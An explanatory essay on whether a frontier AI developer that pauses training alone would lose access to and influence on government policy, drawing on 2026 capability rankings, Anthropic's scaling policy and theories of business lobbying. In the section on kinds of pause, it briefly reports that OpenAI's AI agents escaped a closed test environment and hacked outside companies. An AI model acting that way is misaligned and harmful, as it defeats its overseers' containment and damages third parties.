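# Would an AI developer lose its influence on policy if it left the frontier?

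## Frontier developers, pauses and policy standing

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Each of these models does many kinds of work, from writing software to answering legal questions, whereas older AI systems mostly did one. Only a few companies have the money and computers to train them. Governments regulate these companies and also take their advice on how to regulate. Some of the companies say that their advice counts only while they stay at the frontier, an argument that came up again when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, changed its safety policy in 2026. If they are right, a developer that stopped training because it feared the technology would also give up its say over it. That prospect is one of the main reasons for not stopping, and it goes away if the companies are wrong.

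### Who is at the frontier

The frontier means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and, by extension, the companies that train them. Its boundary depends on the ranking used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their makers, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity.

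Which developer leads is open to dispute, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong on any list of frontier developers for December 2026. The three also dominated the market until recently, as the finance writer Pejic (2026) points out in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. Pejic doubts that OpenAI can keep up, because Anthropic has raised $107 billion around its stock market debut and OpenAI has no such access to public investors. That forecast is about capital, though, and OpenAI ranked first or second on capability in the same month.

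A few other companies are at or near the frontier. When Artificial Analysis relaunched its index in October, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. Two of those companies were Meta and Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose Kimi models anyone can download. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, has moved on and off the frontier. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 gained five points on its predecessor in little more than a month, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed the company level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. By late October none of its models was in the top six. A company can evidently leave the frontier within a few months, and can also return to it.

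### How quickly rivals overtake a company that stops

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Google each had a model that scored higher than Opus 5.5. Anthropic kept first place only because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime. Without that release, it would have fallen to third among companies.

Leads have also been short over a longer period than those three weeks. The research institute Epoch AI keeps its own composite measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the index's top-ranked model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The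 Epoch Brief* (2026). These figures count models, and a company sometimes replaces its own model at the top, so a company's lead can last longer than seven weeks. It can also be shorter, and the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the lead Anthropic could use up in a pause to be less than a month.

A developer that falls to second or third place loses less than one that leaves the frontier, because it still has models that hardly anyone else can match. That scarcity might make officials want to talk to it. The lag between the leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a better measure than rank of how long the scarcity lasts. Once an open-weight model equals a company's best one, the company's models offer a government little that it could not get elsewhere.

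*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, because Kimi's score will not change until Moonshot releases a successor. A developer that paused would be in the same position, because its last model would stay the same while other developers released better ones.

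Other estimates run longer:

- Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, a gap in capability about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- Chinese models, open or not, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by anything from four months to 14, also by Epoch AI's reckoning.
- In cybersecurity, which governments care about a good deal, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the lag that the title gives.

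The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret ones. This is probably because developers can train, deliberately or not, towards questions they have seen. The October relaunch of the Intelligence Index fits this pattern. Most of the new index is based on secret questions or answers, and the best open-weight model went from three points behind the leader to 12 points behind.

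A leading developer that stopped training would probably lose first place within weeks, and free models would probably match its last release within three to ten months. If Anthropic had stopped after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, free models would have caught up between February and September 2027. Pauses by other leading developers would push that date back. Unreleased models could move it in either direction. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they publish anything, so a developer that paused could have a stronger model in reserve, and its rivals could have stronger models than the public rankings show.

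### What counts as a pause

A pause is a developer's decision to stop training more capable models for a time, whether or not others stop. It is unilateral if the developer does not wait for rivals or governments to agree. The technology writer Siegler observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) that no formal agreement to pause or slow down existed. Any developer that had paused then would therefore have done so unilaterally.

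People use the word "pause" for different acts, which set a company back by very different amounts. The most drastic is to stop all training, including updates to products the company already sells. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI was second on the Intelligence Index four months later, so a company can keep its place if the interruption is short enough.

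A narrower option is to stop only capability research. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) describes a pause in which a frontier developer announces that it has ended all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability experiments as well. The staff who did that work move to products and to alignment, which is research on making models do what people intend. The company keeps selling its products, defines the pause in its own terms around its existing teams, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. Responding to a post against unilateral pauses, Irving argues that its objections work against an open-ended shutdown but not against this conditional pause.

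The third act is withholding one model. The company continues training but releases a finished model to only a few users or to none. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, when partners in its Project Glasswing programme used the model to find and fix software flaws before the public had access to it. Withholding a model does not meet the definition of a pause, since the company is still developing the next one. It also weakens a company's position at the frontier much less than a pause would, and may improve it if officials learn that the company has something nobody else has.

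The capability pause is the interesting case for policy standing, because a company that paused would still have customers, revenue, safety researchers and, for some weeks or months, one of the best models in the world.

### Why a government might believe a pause

AI companies have warned for years that their products could be catastrophically dangerous, and many people don't believe they mean it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the common suspicions: that talk of danger advertises how powerful the product is, that it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, or that it prepares the ground for rules that only big, well-connected companies could satisfy. Alexander thinks all of these are false, and points out that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. But even an official who isn't cynical can't tell from a warning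 alone whether a company believes it, because a company that wanted publicity could easily publish the same one.

A costly signal gets round this. It is an act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. For example, a dealer who knows a used car's condition can afford to offer a long guarantee only if the car is sound.

A pause would be expensive for a leading developer. Pejic gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17 billion and its growth as roughly 50% a quarter. If a pause only halted that growth, the company would forgo about $8.5 billion in revenue the next quarter and more in each quarter after that. It would also lose customers to its rivals. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 employees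 of AI companies accepted this reasoning when they petitioned for an international slowdown in the summer of 2026. A company that only wanted to look responsible or raise its share price would be unlikely to pause.

The signal can still fail. A developer that has run out of money, or whose latest training run went badly, also has reasons to stop and would be tempted to call this caution. Outsiders cannot easily check whether training has stopped, especially if the company itself defines what counts as stopping. Irving's version is easier for a company to accept because sales continue and training can resume if nobody follows, but the signal is weaker because the company risks less.

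A company in the lead gives up the most by pausing, so its pause should be the most persuasive. But much of what it gives up is the lead itself. If governments listen to developers because they lead, then a pause that makes a company's message credible also removes governments' reason to listen to it.

### Access, influence and policy standing

Whether that happens depends on what "listening" means, and discussions of the subject often run three things together.

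Access means being invited or consulted by a government, or holding a formal role in its work. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google, Dario Amodei and Sundar Pichai, had access in this sense when they attended a meeting on AI with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, whatever came of the meeting. A photograph accompanying Pejic's article shows them both there.

A developer influences policy when it leads a government to decide something it would not have decided otherwise. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. If so, Anthropic influenced policy by publishing a finding. But it is hard to know what the government would have done without that disclosure, since another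 company's model might have caused the same alarm a few months later. A government can also change course without doing what the company hoped for. Altman's statement that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials is evidence only of access. It would be evidence of influence only if the officials then did something they would not have done anyway.

Policy standing is a company's lasting ability to get access to officials and have governments take it seriously. Suppose a developer stopped training in January and its models had fallen far down the rankings by December. If officials still called its chief executive before drafting a rule, the developer would have kept its standing. A single invitation in February would be very weak evidence of this, because it might reflect the developer's position before it stopped training.

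Governments and developers interact through several channels. At summits, ministers and executives meet for a day or two, usually to agree on a public statement. Voluntary commitments are non-binding promises that companies make at a government's request, such as a promise to test models before release. Testing agreements let government AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine a company's models, often before release. In consultations, a ministry or regulator publishes a proposal and asks for written comments. In hearings, a committee of legislators questions executives in public. Governments also recruit from developers, and developers recruit former officials.

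A pause would affect some of these more than others. Anyone can answer a public consultation, with or without a new model, but a testing agreement is worth less to an institute once the company has nothing new to test. A developer that paused in the hope of regulation would need more than invitations. Its aim would be to bind rivals that had not stopped, so it would need legislators to act while they still cared what it thought. The question is how much standing a developer keeps after it pauses, how long that standing lasts, and whether it is enough to get a law passed.

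## The claim that influence requires staying at the frontier, and its rivals

Anthropic has argued in its Responsible Scaling Policy that a developer loses its power to do good if it stops while its rivals continue. Anthropic first published the policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023 and has revised it several times since.

### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone

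Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed a commitment in earlier versions to bring the risks from the company's own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Under that commitment, Anthropic was supposed to wait if the safeguards for a new model were not ready. Its reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible ones would "lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

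"The public benefit" is vague, and could mean useful products as easily as good laws. A later passage is more specific. Anthropic may decide to go ahead with a model even though the risk from the industry as a whole is high, partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. It must then publish an analysis of the benefits of going ahead, including its "ability to contribute to AI safety research and policy development". Anthropic may therefore cite influence on policy as one justification for building a risky model, so it matters whether staying at the frontier provides that influence.

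Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must wait until it can match them. Neither commitment applies when careless competitors are close behind.

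Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The passage about responsible developers has changed only by the addition of "with" to correct the grammar. The section on competitors has changed more, and since April has said that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification, since the company had always been free to do so. The policy once required a pause under certain conditions, but now makes pausing mostly optional.

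Anthropic has since used that option in a small way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The median top-ranked model has stayed on top for slightly longer than six weeks, so a delay of that length hardly tests whether a developer can leave the frontier and keep its standing.

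### What a leader can do that others cannot

Amodei's case for leading rests on what he calls the Race to the Top. A careful company publishes safety methods that others can copy, and its good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to match them. His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is recruitment (Amodei, 2026). He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

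Amodei thinks all this works better for the leading company, because a leader can pull others upward more strongly, but he concedes in a footnote that it still works to a lesser degree for a company that is not leading. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a point against Anthropic's strategy. If a company can race to the top from second place, or from joint first, it has less reason to speed up the whole field by trying to be first. That is a fair objection to trying to lead regardless of the consequences, but a much weaker argument for leaving the frontier, because the company's models would then also stop being scarce.

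Most of these mechanisms also act on other companies and hardly at all on governments. Ministries, for example, do not lose job candidates to Anthropic. The developer's example, however, could also influence policy. Legislators want to know which safeguards a company can adopt and still compete, and a leading developer that uses a safeguard shows that this is possible. If the same developer fell behind, opponents of regulation could cite it as proof that safety is ruinous, even if it had fallen behind for some other reason.

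A leading developer may also be more persuasive when it asks for a general slowdown. Officials have reason to discount the same request from a developer in fourth place, because a slowdown would give it time to catch up.

Anthropic's record offers some support for this, though less for the importance of being first. In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original one, and that the principles behind these frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. All three call on frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If Anthropic is right about the causes, this is a substantial achievement. But Anthropic was not leading when it published its original policy in autumn 2023, as OpenAI's GPT-4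 was midway through its year as the top model. Anthropic was close enough for rivals to take notice, which fits Amodei's footnote better than his main text.

In the same post Anthropic reported that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. It blamed two obstacles that have little to do with a company's rank. The political climate favoured competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic's own evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower and better studies did not clearly show that the risk was high.

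### Leicht on staying in the room

The policy writer Leicht stated the political version of the claim most plainly in *Anthropic Against Itself* (December 2025). He wrote that a company must stay at the frontier to be relevant to any conversation, particularly if it does not yet have the market value of a technology giant. He added that Anthropic's credibility and "ability to stay in the room" depend on the performance of its models. He presents this as fact, without arguing for it.

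Leicht's qualification about market value implies that a very valuable company could fall behind the frontier and keep its influence on policy. Anthropic was private when he wrote but has since listed its shares, so by his reasoning its influence probably depends less on staying at the frontier than it did a year ago.

Leicht's main subject is what Anthropic does with its place in the room. Besides building frontier models, he argues, it tries to be three things that get in each other's way:

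- As a neutral authority, it publishes what it knows about the effects of AI, such as data on how people use its models at work or a report on a spying campaign that used its coding tool.
- As a policy advocate, it backs particular laws. Its support reassures legislators that a bill is tolerable to industry.
- As a political renegade, it has kept more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors have.

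Anthropic's advocacy damages its authority because opponents suspect that a company that wants regulation will select alarming findings. Leicht doesn't think Anthropic exaggerates, but he thinks the suspicion is enough to make officials discount what it publishes. Keeping its distance from the administration makes the other two roles harder. By late 2025 Anthropic had missed out on an invitation to a high-level White House event on AI, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had repeatedly criticized it in public. Anthropic was a frontier developer throughout, so being at the frontier cannot be sufficient for access, though it may be necessary.

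Leicht thinks Anthropic should give up some of its political positioning and concentrate on supplying information that officials trust. He doubts the value of its advocacy. Its attempt at a compromise on SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill, failed, and he suspects that SB 53 would have passed without its help. Leicht agrees with Anthropic that being at the frontier brings access, but he thinks little influence has come from it.

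### The steps of the argument

For a pause to cost a developer its influence on policy, four things have to be true:

1. Governments consult developers because they lead on capability.
2. A developer that pauses while others continue stops leading.
3. Governments then consult it less.
4. Its safety proposals then fail where they would otherwise have succeeded.

All four are empirical claims. Recent leads have been short, so the best supported is the claim that a developer that pauses stops leading. Anthropic also relies on this claim. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the company conceded that a pause by one developer would be easier to bring about than a coordinated one, but said it would mostly pass the lead to whoever kept going.

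Invitation lists and testing agreements can show whether governments consult the leading AI developers. It is harder to show that governments consult them because they lead. The leading developers of 2026 are also rich and American and employ many experts, and any of these might be the reason. The best evidence on whether governments stop consulting developers that leave the frontier comes from companies that have already fallen behind.

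The claim about failed proposals is the hardest to test because it concerns influence as well as access. It also assumes that frontier developers' safety proposals sometimes succeed. If most fail even while the developers are leading, they would lose little influence by pausing. Anthropic's assessment of Washington and Leicht's of California both suggest that the success rate has been low.

Even if all four claims were true, whether a developer should keep going would still depend on how dangerous its next model is likely to be, and on how much risk a company can justifiably impose on everyone else to keep its say in the rules. The second is a moral question that records of meetings can't settle.

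### Size, money and nationality

Perhaps governments talk to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the same reasons they talk to banks and carmakers. Ministers care about investment, jobs and tax revenue, and increasingly about who owns the data centres their departments run on. None of this depends on whether a company's model ranks first or fifth on a benchmark. A company with a mediocre model will still get a legislator's attention if it is building in that legislator's district. Political scientists have studied this kind of structural power in other industries for decades.

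A company's nationality may matter even more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September plan for slowing AI down, proposes that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would negotiate with China at a later step. Moonshot is Chinese, so it would have no place among the companies setting the standards, however good its models were.

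If this account is right, a large American developer could pause and remain important to Washington. But customers pay Anthropic because its models are among the best, and a long pause would send many of them elsewhere. Its standing would still decline, only later, as revenue and investment fell. Separating the two explanations requires looking at companies whose size and capability don't match, such as a large company with weak models or a small one with an excellent model.

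### Expertise and trust

Officials also need current information about AI. Leicht describes AI policymaking as constantly short of it, and thinks a frontier developer is one of the few bodies that could credibly report a near-disaster. It can see how people use its models, and as a business it has some incentive not to raise false alarms. But a company that stopped training wouldn't immediately lose its experts' knowledge, and in the kind of pause Irving proposes, it would still see how customers used its existing models.

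Some organisations already have standing without frontier models. Amodei's September plan would give outside evaluators access to AI companies much like an employee's. His example is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of other organisations' models. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators on these terms. METR is valuable to a government because of its knowledge and independence.

A passage in the same essay also supports this account, though Amodei probably didn't intend it to. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, and thinks that an extra year or two spent on that work could greatly reduce the risk. He has a coordinated slowdown in mind, but a company that stopped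 alone could learn just as much from today's models. That is hard to reconcile, at least for the first year or so of a pause, with the warning in Anthropic's policy that developers who pause would lose their ability to do safety research.

The same passage also contains the best reason to doubt that expertise lasts. Amodei compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If the models of 2029 differ from today's by as much, the expertise of a developer that left the frontier in 2026 will be of little use in understanding them. How long its knowledge stays useful depends on how fast the field advances, and Amodei believes that progress has become drastically faster since the summer of 2026.

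A paused developer would also be harder to trust than METR, because it would still sell products in competition with the companies it was warning about and would profit if regulators held them back. Officials could discount its warnings for the same reason that, according to Leicht, they discount findings from a company that campaigns for regulation. Even a pause costly enough to prove the company sincere would leave it with a financial interest in restricting its competitors.

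### Ordinary lobbying

On the most sceptical account, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must pursue profit, whatever its founders intended, because only large investors and technology companies can pay for the computers it needs, and they expect a return. Over time, its policy staff will act like those in other industries, supporting regulation in general while resisting the clauses that would hurt the company, or favouring rules that the company already meets and smaller competitors cannot.

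On this view, a developer's reputation for caring about safety makes matters worse. Many of its policy staff come from safety organisations, so officials treat them as advisers and examine their proposals less closely than they would an oil company's. Voluntary safety policies can make legislation seem less urgent, although a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. A sceptic would have expected Anthropic to remove its most demanding commitment, as it did in February 2026. If developers' influence mostly weakens regulation, the public loses nothing when a developer gives it up, and only the company benefits from the argument that "we must race to keep our seat at the table".

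In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was similarly suspicious of Amodei's September essay. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserved the current order would benefit the company in the lead. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that developers could take more time over safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

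Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this account well, because a lobbyist who only wanted to protect Anthropic's profits would be unlikely to make them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called in June for binding rules that would let the authorities stop or reverse the release of a frontier model that failed high safety standards. In November he added that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued.

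A sceptic can answer that an essay commits a company to little. Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but as Nolan notes, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself. Anthropic may be asking for a rule it does not want to follow, or it may be willing to accept the full period if its rivals had to accept it too, which is the argument of version 3.0. The shorter trial fits both readings, as does most of what executives publish, so what their companies did when a legislature was considering a particular bill is better evidence.

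The sceptical account is also incomplete, because even if lobbying by AI developers weakens regulation on the whole, one developer's departure would not end the lobbying. Leicht places Anthropic between the safety organisations and the rest of the industry, so if officials stopped listening to it, the companies they still heard from would be, on average, more hostile to regulation. A company's loss of influence does the public little harm only if the company was pushing for worse policy. A pause would also change what the company wants, because a developer that has stopped training stands to gain from rules that make others stop.

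### What each account predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, and different governments may have different reasons for listening. But the explanations lead to different expectations about a company that falls behind. Most companies that have fallen behind so far did not choose to, and a company that fails may lose more respect than one that stops on purpose. Their histories therefore probably make a pause look somewhat worse than it would be.

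| Why governments listen | Access after the company falls behind | Effect on safety rules | Evidence that would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company leads on capability | Drops within months, as rivals pass its best model | Its proposals fail where they would have succeeded | Governments go on consulting a developer for years after its models have fallen behind |
| Size, money and nationality | Holds as long as revenue, investment and jobs do | Influence rises and falls with the company's economic weight | A small developer gains access through one excellent model, or a giant loses access when its models slip |
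| Expertise and trust | Declines slowly, and faster if experts leave or the company becomes partisan | Officials go on using its evidence, until the evidence is out of date | Officials stop calling although the company still has its experts and its reputation |
| Ordinary lobbying | Follows the lobbying budget, whatever the models are like | Rules get no weaker, and may get stricter | A developer's lobbying makes a law stricter at the developer's own expense |

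## What theories of business influence predict

Political scientists have argued for about fifty years over why governments listen to some companies more than others. Four of their theories apply to a developer that pauses. They trace business influence to the investment companies control, the information they hold, the help they give politicians who already agree with them, and voters' indifference. The theories predate the argument about pausing, so nobody designed them to defend an AI company's strategy.

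### Structural power

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in politics that no other interest group shares. Voters punish governments for unemployment and slow growth, but in a market economy companies decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. A government cannot order them to invest, so it has to make investing attractive with subsidies, tax breaks, roads and favorable laws. Blokland stresses in *Politics is no Match for Business* that this requires no conspiracy. Lindblom's official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into deferring to business, because anyone who understands the job will do so.

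Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened outside Berlin in 2022. It was to employ 12,000 people at first, in a state of about 2.5 million people that many residents had left. Senior state politicians met Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and took on a long list of tasks for the factory, from changing zoning to moving a railway station. They would have had the same reasons to help even if Tesla had made only the third-best electric car.

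Frontier developers have this ordinary kind of structural power through the data centres they fill and the people they employ, and another kind because other countries depend on their models. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and almost every other state gets access to it through cloud services and programming interfaces. Their continued access depends partly on the commercial decisions of foreign companies. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) is close to Lindblom in arguing that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including how fast to build it and when to release it.

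If a developer paused training, its investment would probably fall before its revenue did, because it would have less reason to fill new data centres. If Lindblom is right, its influence on policy would shrink along with its economic weight, regardless of its place in the rankings.

But a pause is also a withdrawal of investment, which Lindblom thought governments fear. A leading developer that stopped might get more attention from ministers. They would want to know how to get the company to start again, while the company would want to talk about making its rivals stop. Structural power helps a company win favours that let it grow, but it is much less clearly useful to a company that wants its whole industry to slow down.

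In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke quote a related objection from the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who argued that the fear of losing investment can put a subject on the agenda but "cannot tell governments what to do". A paused developer would still have to persuade officials to adopt a particular rule.

Culpepper and Reinke reply that companies can also use structural power deliberately, when they bargain. The strength of that power depends on the company's outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses the government's offer. Their evidence is the bank rescues of 2008. Healthy American banks accepted government capital they did not want because they expected to earn much of their future income in a market that American regulators controlled. In Britain, one large bank that earned most of its revenue abroad refused, and wrecked the government's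 plan to recapitalise the whole industry. In both countries, banks close to failure had to take whatever terms they could get.

An American developer would have a weak outside option against Washington, because Washington regulates its home market. If its revenue dwindled during a long pause, it would start to resemble the failing banks. A developer that intends to bargain should therefore do so early, while it still has enough revenue to be able to refuse.

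### Access goods

Officials need information as well as investment. *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (Bouwen 2002) explains lobbying in Brussels as a trade. Companies supply information that is crucial to making EU policy, which Bouwen calls "access goods", and officials give them access in return. A company's access depends on what it can supply and how badly the institution needs it.

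An official drafting a rule on frontier AI models wants to know what the models can do and what a safeguard would cost, and developers know more about both than almost anyone in government. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their ignorance and turn to dominant technology companies for help, although these companies have a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators then find it hard not to defer to the companies they regulate.

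Miethe, in *The Logic of Access to European Commission Expert Groups*, extended Bouwen's theory to cover changes over time, using the delays to eCall, a system that calls the emergency services when a car crashes. She argues that when the Commission's information needs change, its negotiating partners can change too. By this reasoning, officials writing rules for models already on sale would still need a paused developer, but those preparing for models two generations ahead would rather talk to a company that is training them.

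### What an official loses by dropping one developer

If policymakers give companies access in exchange for information, a company should get less access when other companies have the same information. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much less.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models will have a dangerous capability. If it does and no rule is in place, the damage will be $1,000 million. A rule would prevent all the damage but cost $200 million whether or not the danger was real. Without further information, the official should do nothing, because the expected damage is $100 million and the rule costs twice that.

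Now suppose that each developer training such models has a 90% chance of noticing the capability, if it exists, and telling the official. Developers never raise false alarms, and one developer's mistake makes another's no more likely. The official introduces the rule only after a warning. If the official listens to *k* developers, the chance that all of them miss a real danger is 0.1^*k*, and the expected cost in millions of dollars is:

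0.1 × [(1 − 0.1^*k*) × 200 + 0.1^*k* × 1,000] = 20 + 80 × 0.1^*k*

| Developers the official listens to | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100 million |
| One | 90% | $28 million |
| Two | 99% | $20.8 million |
| Three | 99.9% | $20.08 million |

An official who listens to three developers loses $0.72 million by dropping one of them. The loss rises to $72 million if the official drops the only developer that has seen the new capability. If all three developers would always miss the same dangers, the official loses nothing by dropping one.

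On these assumptions, a top-ranked developer can still be easy to replace, because the companies just behind it know nearly the same things. Anthropic was probably hard to replace for a while in April 2026, after it disclosed what Claude Mythos could do. A developer that paused after a discovery like that would be valuable until its rivals made the same discovery. It would then have little new to offer, unless it found something in its existing models that everyone else had missed.

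The illustration also assumes that developers are candid. Older information from an honest developer can be worth a good deal, but only when developers with better information withhold it. Suppose the two developers still training keep quiet because a warning would delay their own products. The paused developer is willing to talk, but it has only older models to study, so its chance of foreseeing the danger is just 30%. Listening to it still reduces the official's expected cost from $100 million to $76 million, so dropping it would cost the official $24 million. If the other two were candid, dropping it would cost only $0.24 million.

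### Lobbying as a subsidy

Many groups get access to legislators without inside information to trade or investment to offer. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain this, and also why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists were buying votes or changing minds, they would do better to concentrate on the undecided.

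Hall and Deardorff's answer is that lobbyists are helping their allies to do more. They assume that:

- legislators have to work at an issue to have much influence on it;
- they have too little time and too few staff for everything they want to do;
- they care about several issues at once;
- they care about some of those issues more than others;
- lobbyists, by contrast, specialise.

A legislator who wants an AI safety bill must spend staff time on it that could have gone to health care or farming. A lobbyist who supplies analysis, drafts an amendment and counts likely votes helps the staff get more done on the bill in each hour.

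Hall and Deardorff compare a lobbyist's help to a matching grant, in which the recipient must contribute something to receive the money. Saving a legislator an hour would do less for the lobbyist, because the legislator could spend most of that hour on other issues. Help that is useful only if the legislator also works on a particular bill draws effort towards that bill, without changing the legislator's opinions.

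Hall and Deardorff predict that legislators will give access to like-minded groups that cannot help them win elections, citing think tanks and charities that regularly testify before Congress or brief its members. None of those groups needs a frontier model to do this. A paused developer should therefore keep its access to sympathetic legislators for as long as it can pay good policy staff. Legislators do need to know that a lobbyist shares their goals, and a costly pause would be good evidence of that.

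This kind of access is limited because it comes from people who already agree. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to avoid opponents and seldom approach the undecided. If only a few legislators wanted to restrict frontier training, a paused developer could have excellent access to all of them and still lose the vote. It might also lose some allies, since a legislator who liked the company because it was beating China would no longer have that reason to work with it after the pause.

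### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that matters greatly to managers but interests few other people. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2012) concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is an issue's importance to the average voter, compared with other political issues. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains that when salience is low, managers rely on their capacity to lobby and on the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise. When voters start to care about an issue, politicians have a reason to overrule the managers.

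AI already had wide public attention in 2026, and a pause by a leading developer would draw more. If Culpepper is right, that attention would weaken every developer's influence over the rules, including that of the developer that paused. A company that wants rules its rivals oppose could still gain overall, because the rivals would lose the advantage of settling policy in private. Of the four theories, only Culpepper's implies that a pause could help a developer's proposals by weakening business as a whole.

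Campaigning in public would be an unusual tactic. Bell and Hindmoor, in *Influence Rather Than Power*, interviewed corporate lobbyists in Australia and argue that lobbyists mostly use persuasion to reach quiet agreements, and that companies usually turn to power only when persuasion has failed. But a developer that had lost its private meetings with policymakers would have less to lose by going public. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which analyses submissions to the EU's consultation on AI regulation, suggests that organisations with less direct access have stronger incentives to campaign in public.

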